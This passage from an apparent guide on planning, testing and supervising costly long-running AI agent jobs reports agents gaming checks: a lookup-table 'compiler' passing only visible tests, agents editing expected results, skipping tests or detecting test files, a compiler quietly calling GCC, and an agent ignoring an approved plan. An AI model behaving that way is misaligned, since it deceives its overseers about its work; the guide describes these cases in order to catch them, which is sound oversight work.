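Editing also damaged correct plans. When nobody supervised the execution of an alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time after people had edited it. The participants were crowd workers offered a bonus of five pence per good result, so someone spending $3,000 on their own project would presumably take more care.

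Professionals also take shortcuts when they review plans. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or meant to inspect the result. Accepting a plan for those reasons is reasonable when a run costs $4 but not when it costs $3,000. A polished plan also leaves out whatever the agent never saw. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which was documented only deep in another team's wiki.

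The researchers then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests separately, so that a reviewer can comment on each. Sixteen developers used it to plan one new feature in an unfamiliar program and an ordinary plan mode to plan another. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 without it. With the tool, developers made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections to what the software should do, compared with 7. In 7 of the 32 sessions across both modes, the developer neither changed nor questioned anything.

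All 32 resulting programs passed every test of the requested features, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were too crude to show whether plan review is useful for small, clearly described jobs. One program passed them all even though the agent had stopped after the server part and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

A better measure is whether the agents followed the commitments that developers had added to the plans. They followed 31 of 33 with the new tool and 11 of 18 without it, or 42 of 51 overall. The two sets of commitments differed, so the tool may not account for the whole gap. In one case, a developer wanted to avoid editing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan specified a shared component. The agent built the component but used it in only one place and edited the rest separately. Approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow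 the plan, so the buyer should attach a check to every commitment that matters.

The ten extra minutes would cost about $20 at $120 an hour. By the break-even rule for preparation, that time pays for itself in the running example if it raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. It probably wouldn't pay for itself on the study's own runs, which cost about $4 each.

But buyers should be wary of feeling reassured. The developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using the tool, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer interface likewise helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, without making their judgements meaningfully more accurate. The experiment in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) suggests that asking the model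 to explain its plan helps buyers judge it more than asking the model to refine it. Explanations helped people judge plans correctly, while refinement seemed to raise their trust but not their accuracy.

The buyer should ask the agent for its reasons, its assumptions and a list of what it couldn't inspect. The buyer should then look for facts that only people in the company know. Asking for a tidier version is probably a waste of time.

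### Splitting the job

If the agent rewrites the whole invoicing program at once, a single serious mistake can spoil $3,000 of work. Having the agent deliver the program in pieces, with somebody checking each one before the next begins, limits the damage to one piece.

Suppose there are n pieces of equal size, and the 40% chance of success is the chance that all of them come out right. Each piece then succeeds with probability 0.4^(1/n). Suppose also that every extra piece adds $60 to the cost of review, because the reviewer has to get back into the job each time. The buyer repeats only the pieces that fail, so the expected cost is

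($3,400 + $60 × (n − 1)) / 0.4^(1/n).

| Pieces | Chance that each succeeds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $8,500 |
| 2 | 63% | $5,470 |
| 5 | 83% | $4,370 |
| 10 | 91% | $4,320 |
| 20 | 96% | $4,750 |
| 50 | 98% | $6,460 |

Splitting a run into a few pieces gives most of the saving. Nielsen recommends pieces of 5 to 15 minutes so that a crashed run can resume near where it stopped. That would divide the invoicing run into at least 96 pieces, which is fine for automatic restarts but far too many for a person to review.

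Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, ran their system on 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for $294 in total. It proved 508 of them, or 76%, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They put the cost of one pass by an earlier system, Hilbert, at close to $170,000 in the text and about $163,000 in a table.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because Hilbert's cost is an estimate and Hilbert used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more expensive model than the DeepSeek-V4-Flash behind Goedel-Architect. A fairer test used the DeepSeek model throughout, on 200 of the problems. A single agent with the same kinds of tools and up to 32 attempts per problem solved 54.5%, while Goedel-Architect solved 76.0%. On an easier set of problems, Hilbert's method with the DeepSeek model solved 84% and Goedel-Architect solved 99%.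 Splitting the work well does help, but by far less than a factor of 500.

The system first writes a blueprint, which lists smaller claims (lemmas) that together imply the theorem and records which lemmas depend on which. It sends each lemma to a separate prover, which receives only that lemma and the ones it may rely on. Lean checks every proof. If a prover fails, it reports either that the lemma seems to be false, with a counterexample if it has one, or that the lemma is too hard and needs splitting further. The system then revises the blueprint to address the failures and keeps the finished proofs. It solved 200 problems with its first blueprints and a total of 508 after up to 16 rounds of revision. Here too, correction costs little because each round repeats only the parts that failed.

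The system often divided a problem badly. On 292 of the 672 problems, at least one lemma was false. For one problem, the blueprint assumed that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits, but Lean's library stores the digits in reverse order. Other lemmas depended on this assumption, so the system had to replace them too. Revising an early lemma can also invalidate finished proofs that rely on it.

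For nine hard problems, the main obstacle was finding a good way to divide the problem. Chung and colleagues ran the system 4 to 12 times on each without success, then gave it a proof in ordinary language as a guide, and it solved all nine. A buyer who knows the invoicing business may help in the same way by suggesting where to divide the program.

Lean checks that the lemmas together prove the theorem, but most jobs have no equivalent check. The tax module might round every line of an invoice while the totals module rounds once at the end. Both could pass their own tests and the invoice could still be a cent wrong, so the buyer needs to check the assembled program as well. With five pieces and a $400 final check, the expected cost is about $4,770. Even if a bad fit meant starting again, splitting would still beat the single run as long as the pieces fitted together more than 56% of the time.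 It helps to divide the job where the parts exchange little information, and to specify shared rules, such as how to round, in the brief.

### Making trial runs

A trial run is a cheap run that the buyer makes to find faults in the brief. It can use a weaker model, a sample of the data or a small budget. It is good at exposing problems that occur early in a run, such as a misread instruction, a missing password or a broken tool. If one brief in five has a fault that would ruin the full run, and trials catch half of those faults, trials save an average of $340 per job.

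Pu and colleagues used repeated trials to sort missing details by importance, and a buyer can do the same. A detail was critical if agents failed every time without it, and its absence was harmless if they always succeeded. If their results varied, the agents were guessing. For example, if three cheap runs of the invoicing brief handled refunds in three different ways, that would show that the brief doesn't specify how to handle them.

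Agreement between trials doesn't guarantee that the agents did the intended task. For 18 of the 233 edited versions of one set of office tasks, the agents consistently completed a different task from the one intended. For instance, deleting an age range from a request to find certain users leaves a sensible request to find all users. Someone therefore has to read the trial results as well as compare them.

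Trials with a weaker model can mislead in both directions. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, DeepSeek-v2 solved 13% of problems when it had found out from the user which files to change and 5% when it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. A trial with DeepSeek would make missing file names look like a serious fault in the brief, even though the stronger model could mostly find the files itself. A more capable model can also hide a gap in the brief by guessing correctly, as Qwen 3 Coder sometimes did.

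Gulati and colleagues ranked tasks by each model's success on them, then compared the rankings for pairs of models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.78 to 0.87 on one set of office tasks but only 0.34 to 0.67 across all their benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.34 means that two models' rankings agree on which of two tasks is harder about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. It is therefore more useful to know how a cheap model misreads the brief than whether it succeeds.

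A sample of the data can predict an average quite well. Goedel-Architect solved 76.0% of the 200-problem sample and 75.6% of the full set. The match was partly luck, because a sample of this size is typically off by about three points, and the full set was allowed up to 16 rounds of revision, compared with 8 for the sample. Samples are much worse at finding rare faults. If 1% of the old orders use a format that breaks the new program, a random sample of 50 orders will miss them all 61% of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss them all 5% of the time.

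Results from a small budget are a poor guide to what a large one can achieve. Goedel-Architect had a 30% success rate after its first blueprints and eventually reached 76%, so someone who stopped after those blueprints might have given up on it too early.

Short trials also miss the faults that come with long runs. Nielsen lists network failures, server restarts, limits imposed by outside services, and overflow of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A random fault that occurs once in 100 hours on average has a 1% chance of appearing in a one-hour trial, a 21% chance in the invoicing run and a 99% chance in a 19-day run. If the context window overflows only on the second day, no number of one-hour trials will reveal the problem.

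None of these researchers tested how well a small trial predicts the outcome of the full run, so the evidence here is indirect. A successful trial is a reason to think that the brief is clear and the tools work, but it is much weaker evidence that the full run will succeed.

### Setting a spending limit

Without a limit on each part of a job, most of the money can go to the parts the AI can't solve. Goedel-Architect spent an average of $0.21 on each problem it solved and $1.14 on each one it didn't, so the 164 unsolved problems took about $187 of the $294 total.

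It would have been worse without a separate limit for each lemma. A prover that reaches the limit must write down what it tried, where it got stuck and what might help. On one problem, a prover ran out of budget on a claim about polynomials but explained how to break the claim into cases. The next blueprint used those cases, and every one was proved. The buyer should likewise reserve a little of the budget for a report from any run that has to stop.

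The costs of similar past runs, with some room for normal variation, are a better guide to the spending limit than the agent's cost forecast, which will probably be too low. If similar runs cost $3,000 on average, a limit of $4,000 might be reasonable. The software around the agent should enforce the limit.

When a run reaches the limit, the buyer should ignore the money already spent when deciding whether to continue. A good answer from a fresh start costs $8,500 on average, so another $1,000 is worth paying if it raises the chance of success by more than 1,000/8,500, or about 12 percentage points. The agent's report should help the buyer judge whether that is likely.

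### A checklist for the $3,000 run

For the invoicing job, the whole preparation might look like this, with the buyer's time at $120 an hour.

| Step | What to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Require identical invoices for last year's 40,000 orders. Forbid emails to customers and changes to the live database. Allow 20 to 30 hours. | $120 |
| Questions | Have a cheap model ask about three questions, then let the main model ask its own. Put the answers in the brief. | $60 |
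| Plan | Ask for reasons, assumptions and anything the agent couldn't inspect. Attach a check to each important commitment. | $120 |
| Split | Divide the program into about five parts. Fix the rounding rules and data formats they share. Plan a final check of the whole. | $60 |
| Trials | Run the brief three times with a cheap model on 300 orders, then briefly with the main model. Read the results. | $210 |
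| Limit | Allow $800 for each part, or $4,000 in all. Require a report from any part that reaches its limit. | $30 |

The preparation costs $600 in total, which covers a little over four hours of work and $90 of computing. Even if the program could not be divided and the buyer had to pay for a single run, the preparation would pay for itself by raising the chance of success from 40% to just over 43%. A buyer with only an hour should spend it on the brief and the questions, because the experiments found larger and more consistent gains from supplying missing details than from reviewing plans.

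## Building tests and proof checks before the run

The invoicing brief requires the new program's invoices to match the old one's for all of last year's 40,000 orders. That comparison is an exact check, a mechanical test that settles whether a result meets a stated requirement. An agent that can run the check can find a mistake, fix it and check again hundreds of times within one run. Without the check, a person has to find the mistakes, and fixing each one may take a round of the correction loop.

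Suppose the first version of the new program has eight faults, and each one hides the next, so a reviewer finds only one at a time. Even if each repair costs $300 instead of the full $3,000, and each review costs $400, fixing all eight costs $5,600. It also takes eight days if the reviewer needs a day per round. An agent with the check might fix the same faults overnight.

Under the break-even rule for preparation, a check that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% is worth almost 24 hours of work at $120 an hour when a run costs $3,000, but less than three hours when a run costs $3.

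### The C compiler project

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a large job that depended on this kind of checking. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write from scratch a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

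Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Nobody assigned tasks, so an agent usually picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a small file, and merged its work with the other agents' when it finished. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them.

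People still corrected the work by changing the tests. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* made this point about the project's supposed autonomy. The $20,000 covers only computing. If Carlini had spent the whole two weeks on the project, his time would have added $9,600 at $120 an hour.

Running every test took too long, and the agents would spend hours on it because they can't tell how much time has passed. Carlini gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could see when a test that used to pass had started to fail. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered more of the suite. At any one time, sixteen independent 10% samples include about 81% of the tests, and sixteen 1% samples include only 15%, so running the full suite now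 and then is still necessary.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini added a regression pipeline, which tests every change against the features that already work, and stricter rules to block changes that broke them. These checks protected the finished work, but when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke something else.

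The kernel was harder to divide among the agents. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so 16 agents can work on 16 failures, but building the kernel is one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the randomly chosen files. If it failed, the test could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. With one faulty file among 1,000, halving the suspects each time finds it in about ten builds. Some files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also needed a way to find those pairs.

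The invoicing buyer could use the old program in the same way. If the job has five parts with fixed data formats between them, the agent can run each new part with the other four old ones and immediately see which new part produces an amount that is off by a cent.

The finished compiler had serious weaknesses despite its 99% pass rate. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and had assigned one agent to make the compiled code efficient, but even with every optimisation turned on, that code was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation turned off. A test that only checks whether a program gives the correct answers will pass a slow program. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a working program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.

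The agents also failed on a small piece of 16-bit code that an x86 computer needs to start Linux. Their compiler could generate it, but the result was more than 60 KB and Linux allows 32 KB. The compiler therefore calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating, since the brief had asked for no dependencies. The kernel still starts, so a test that only starts the kernel can't detect the substitution, but repeating it on a machine without GCC would. The buyer of the invoicing program should likewise run the final check on a machine without the old program, in case the new one calls it.

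### Hidden tests

The check in the invoicing brief has a worse flaw. An agent could pass it by writing a program that stores last year's 40,000 invoices in a table and prints the matching one for each order. That program would fail on the first order of the new year.

Agents sometimes pass the tests they can see without solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests, one that the agents could run freely and one that they never saw. In a C compiler task, an agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing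 the run kept the lookup table because it selected the version with the higher score on the visible tests.

Deliberate tricks like that were rare. More often the agents built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One SQL database passed every visible test because each used a single feature, but it passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features. Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap between the two scores reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. That use of the term is too broad, since it covers failures like the database's. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of gaming. But a buyer has to reject the program whether or not the agent gamed the tests.

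The problem was worse in larger programs. Among tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, the largest difference between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points, while above 25,000 lines it reached 100. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the runs cost less than $20 each on average, so these results are a poor basis for forecasting the difference in a $3,000 run. Still, a perfect visible score on a large program is weak evidence that it will pass the hidden tests.

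When Zhao and colleagues showed the agent additional tests that combined features, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. It makes sense to show the agent some combinations and withhold others. The invoicing buyer could show it tests of refunds on discounted orders and withhold tests of the same refunds in a foreign currency, as long as the brief covers all three features.

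The buyer could give the agent 30,000 orders and withhold 10,000, in two batches of 5,000. Once the buyer tells the agent which orders in the first batch went wrong, the agent can patch those particular cases, so those orders no longer show whether the program works in general. The buyer can then use the second batch to test the patched program. Epoch AI uses MirrorCode's hidden tests to rule out lookup tables.

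The buyer should also keep the tests in a copy that the agent can't edit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents changing the expected results, skipping tests, and writing code that behaves differently when it detects a test file's name.

### Checking a proof that nobody can read

A formal proof covers every case, while tests cover only the examples they try, and a computer can check a proof that is far too long for a person to read. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code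 at one line per second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years.

A Lean theorem consists of a statement, which is the claim, and a proof of that claim. Lean checks the proof, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns users about this. It also tells them to treat an AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as if its author might be trying to deceive them.

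In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. That was easy to answer here because neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the formal statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained one that experts had examined carefully.

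The second is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people confirmed that it did. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier, 13-million-line proof, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent Buzzard one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted files.

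The next step is to check that the code proves that particular statement, because an author could change a definition somewhere in 17 million lines so that a theorem with the right name means something trivial. The community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The final check is whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean. Lean has had a bug that could let false proofs through, so the community used several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run code that might interfere with them.

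*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest check took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A few checks gave no verdict at first, but none of these was a rejection. Two older checkers couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Another ran out of its permitted steps on five files, then accepted them under a higher limit. A buyer's tests also need to distinguish a rejection from a missing verdict, because a test that crashes doesn't show whether the program is right.

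In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) independently repeated the main checks and later confirmed a version with only about 76,000 lines.

People still have to read the theorem statements, but these are very short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines for all five theorems in the release, though the terms in them depend on definitions in Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines. It is that every complex number *s* for which the zeta function ζ(*s*) equals 0 has real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even integer.

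One way to test such a statement is to remove each condition and see what changes. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. Removing the condition about 1 makes no difference, though only by luck. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's ζ has an accidental value there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false without the condition. David Loeffler, who worked on the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), first announced the statement without this condition, and two other mathematicians noticed the problem.

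Buzzard gives a simpler example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. An agent could spend its whole budget looking for a proof of a statement that is too strong, like this one, because no proof exists. It is easier to miss that a statement is too weak, because the agent will succeed in proving it.

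### Gaps in the specification

An exact check covers only what somebody specified. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

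A proof about software can also leave out requirements that matter. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. No amount of testing could provide this guarantee. But a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or readable by other software. This is a good reason to use tests and proofs together, and the converted library also passed a test suite.

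*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such gaps let bad work through, using 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the program seemed to break. It kept a test only if a known correct solution passed it, and a second agent threw out tests of anything the task hadn't asked for. The new tests showed that 34.4% of the attempts broke a requirement. The figure was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 54% on SWE-Marathon, which has much longer tasks but supplied only 28 of the attempts. AI agents made all these judgements, so some may be wrong.

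Some of the failures were honest oversights. One task required a way to assign values to parts of a list, including in reverse order. The program worked when the new values came from another list but failed when a list was assigned to itself, a case the tests didn't cover. In another task, the tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The agent cut off the end of its file to make it smaller, which made it impossible to decompress.

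### Finding the gaps before launch

Yao and colleagues' methods also suggest a way to look for gaps before paying for the full run. For the invoicing job, it might work like this.

1. **List every requirement in the brief and write down which test covers it.** The 40,000 orders cover the amounts on the invoices. They don't cover speed, invalid orders, or a tax rate that changes next year. Each of these needs a new test or a note for the person who will review the result. Readable code, for example, needs a person or a fallible automatic judge.
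2. **Run the tests on the old program.** It should pass all of them, twice, on different days. If its invoices include the date of printing, the two sets won't match and no program can pass. The buyer should also look for mistakes in the old invoices, because an exact comparison will force the agent to copy them.
3. **Run the tests on an empty program.** Any test that it passes proves nothing.
4. **Break a copy of the old program on purpose.** Round in the wrong place, skip a discount or use last year's tax rate, one change at a time. If the tests still pass, they have a gap. Programmers call this mutation testing.
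5. **Try to cheat.** Ask a cheap model to pass the visible tests without doing the job. If a lookup table or a hidden call to the old program gets through the final check, change the check.
6. **Examine the programs from the trial runs.** When one breaks a requirement but passes the tests, write a test that catches it, and confirm that the old program passes the new test.

The last step is probably the most valuable. When Yao and colleagues' system wrote new tests without seeing any attempts, it caught only 13.4% of the faulty attempts. After it examined up to three real attempts per task, it caught 72.4%, for about $32 a task. People are bad at predicting how an agent will go wrong, and apparently AI systems are too, but a few cheap attempts reveal many of its mistakes.

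The new tests need careful review before the full run. About half of the attempts that this cheaper method rejected had passed the full audit, mostly because the task descriptions were unclear. If a test requires something the brief doesn't mention, the agent will waste money on it. If the buyer wants that requirement, it belongs in the brief.

All six steps might take a day of the buyer's time, or $960. If earlier preparation has raised the chance of success to 60%, the day would pay for itself by raising that chance to just over 72%.

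## Watching and redirecting a run in progress

The invoicing run takes 24 hours and costs $125 an hour. During that time, the buyer can read a progress summary, answer a question from the agent, redirect the run with a correction, stop it, or return it to a saved state, a stored copy of its progress from which it can resume.

Nielsen gives a small example. ChatGPT was drawing ten thumbnail ideas for a video, which would have taken about half an hour because the image model was slow. The video's narrator says a design has to "thread the needle", and ChatGPT drew one needle and thread after another. Nielsen checked about halfway through, stopped the run and asked for thumbnails without needles, which saved 15 minutes. Stopping the invoicing run at the same point would save 12 hours and $1,500.

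### How often to look

A check-in is a planned moment during a run at which a person looks at progress and may redirect it. Suppose each check-in costs k, the agent takes λ wrong turns per dollar spent, and the buyer looks after every g dollars. The check-ins then add k/g to each dollar of the run. A wrong turn happens on average halfway between two looks, so the agent wastes about g/2 before anybody notices. The total extra cost per dollar is

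k/g + λg/2.

A longer gap shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

g = √(2k/λ).

If a check-in costs $100 (50 minutes of the buyer's time at $120 an hour) and the agent takes one wrong turn per $2,000, the best gap between check-ins is about $630 of spending. That means four check-ins in a $3,000 run, roughly one every five hours, plus the normal review at the end.

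| Check-ins | Gap | Cost of looking | Expected waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $0 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| 1 | $1,500 | $100 | $1,125 | $1,225 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $200 | $750 | $950 |
| 4 | $600 | $400 | $450 | $850 |
| 8 | $333 | $800 | $250 | $1,050 |

These totals leave out the cost of checking the repairs. The exact number of check-ins isn't critical, since using three or five instead of four adds at most $25 to the cost. The first one or two give most of the benefit.

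The buyer can roughly estimate λ from past runs. If random wrong turns caused every failure, a share e^(−λC) of unwatched runs would succeed, where C is the price of a run. A 40% success rate implies one wrong turn per $3,270, which calls for three check-ins. If preparation has raised the success rate to 60%, two are enough. An agent that takes one wrong turn per $2,000 is quite unreliable and would succeed in only 22% of unwatched runs.

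The most important assumption is that a look reveals the wrong turn. If each look has only a 50% chance of doing so, the average waste per wrong turn triples, from half a gap to one and a half gaps. The best gap falls to $365, and the extra cost rises from 32 to 55 cents per dollar of the run. Looks that cost twice as much but revealed every wrong turn would lower the extra cost to 45 cents. So a buyer who suspects that looks are missing wrong turns should make them more thorough before making them more frequent. If the agent's summary always omits the fact that would reveal the wrong turn, reading the summary more often won't help.

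The formula also assumes that the run can restart from just before the wrong turn. If it can restart only from the previous check-in, every wrong turn wastes everything spent since that check-in, and the best gap becomes √(k/λ), or about $450.

Another assumption is that wrong turns are equally likely throughout the run. But if the AI misreads the brief, the work is wrong from the start, so it makes sense to do the first check early, perhaps after $200 has been spent.

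The formula counts only money spent on computing. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost about $137 a day, so with the same k and λ the buyer would check it every four and a half days. If each day of delay also cost the business $500, the buyer should check about every two days. Running the o3 preview would have cost $630 in less than two minutes, too quickly for anyone to check it.

People can tell from their corrections whether they are checking too late. If they check after every $630 of spending, the agent should have spent about $315 after a mistake, on average, by the time someone catches it. If corrections usually undo much more than $315 of work, the checks are too far apart or are missing mistakes.

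### Going back to a saved state

Suppose the buyer checks the invoicing run at $2,000 and finds that the agent started using the wrong rounding rule just after $1,600. If the software saved the run's state at $1,600, the buyer can go back to it and lose $400 of work and about three hours. Otherwise, the buyer has to start again and loses $2,000 of work and 16 hours. Saving a state usually costs very little, so the software can do it far more often than a person checks the run.

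A saved state has to contain more than the files. Nielsen's list includes the plan and the agent's place in it, the tool settings, the prompts, the model's parameters and random seeds, and digital fingerprints that show whether outside sources have changed. Nielsen also distinguishes a warm resume, in which the original environment is still running, from a cold one, which rebuilds everything on a fresh machine. The buyer should try a cold resume during a trial run, because a crashed server will require one.

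Restoring a saved state can't unsend an email. If the agent repeats a step that affects the outside world, it might send the same invoice twice. This is another reason for the brief to forbid such steps.

After going back to an earlier point, the buyer has to add a correction, or the agent may well make the same mistake again. Giving the correction at the current point instead keeps all the work, and is fine for an isolated mistake, such as a wrong label. But when later work depends on the mistake, going back is probably better. Gulati and colleagues found that agents did worse when they learned a missing detail halfway through than near the start, which suggests that they have trouble undoing their own early assumptions.

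The choice between continuing, going back and starting over depends on what each will cost from now on. Suppose the invoicing run has cost $2,000 so far. It has a 20% chance of success if it continues, and a 60% chance if it returns to the point where it had cost $1,600 and resumes with a correction. If it fails, it has to start over, at an expected cost of $8,500.

| Choice | Computing and review | Expected cost of failure | Total |
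|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $1,400 | 80% × $8,500 | $8,200 |
| Go back to $1,600 | $1,800 | 40% × $8,500 | $5,200 |
| Start over | – | – | $8,500 |

As with the spending limit, the $2,000 already spent shouldn't affect the decision to continue. Nielsen warns that people who have waited 20 hours are very reluctant to stop, even when the results look poor, and end up accepting bad work. Buyers may be making this mistake if they defend a run by quoting what it has cost, or accept something they would have rejected on the first day. It helps to write down a stopping rule before launch, such as "go back if fewer than half of the visible orders match by $2,000."

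But people can also stop a run too soon. Even without a saved state, continuing this run is better than starting over if it has more than about a 16% chance of success, because finishing it would cost only another $1,400 in computing and review.

A user who stops a run can also keep the useful work it has done. In one of Nielsen's examples, an agent spends 15 hours collecting data and then 5 hours analysing it badly. The user can keep the data and repeat only the analysis. In another, a nine-hour survey of competitors has covered the most important quarter of them by the third hour. A manager with a board meeting takes that part and finishes the rest at the weekend.

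### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. Four to eight hours is an estimate of how long a person would need, so the agents may have run for much less time. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

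OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. That is probably right, but the figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have succeeded without steering. The figure also implies that up to half of the successes needed no help after launch.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Even a researcher who did nothing but watch agents would have less than 20 minutes for each hour of agent work.

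Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which people interrupt more often.

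Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). They interrupted 17% of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% of the time because they had changed the requirements. Claude's reasons for stopping on its own included offering a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing passwords or access (12%). Better preparation could have prevented many of these stops. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it.

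Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may therefore need fewer check-ins as models improve, unless they start attempting longer jobs as a result.

This evidence is a weak guide to a 24-hour run. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

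### Approving out of habit

Some agents ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

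The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real buyer. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people get used to clicking "yes".

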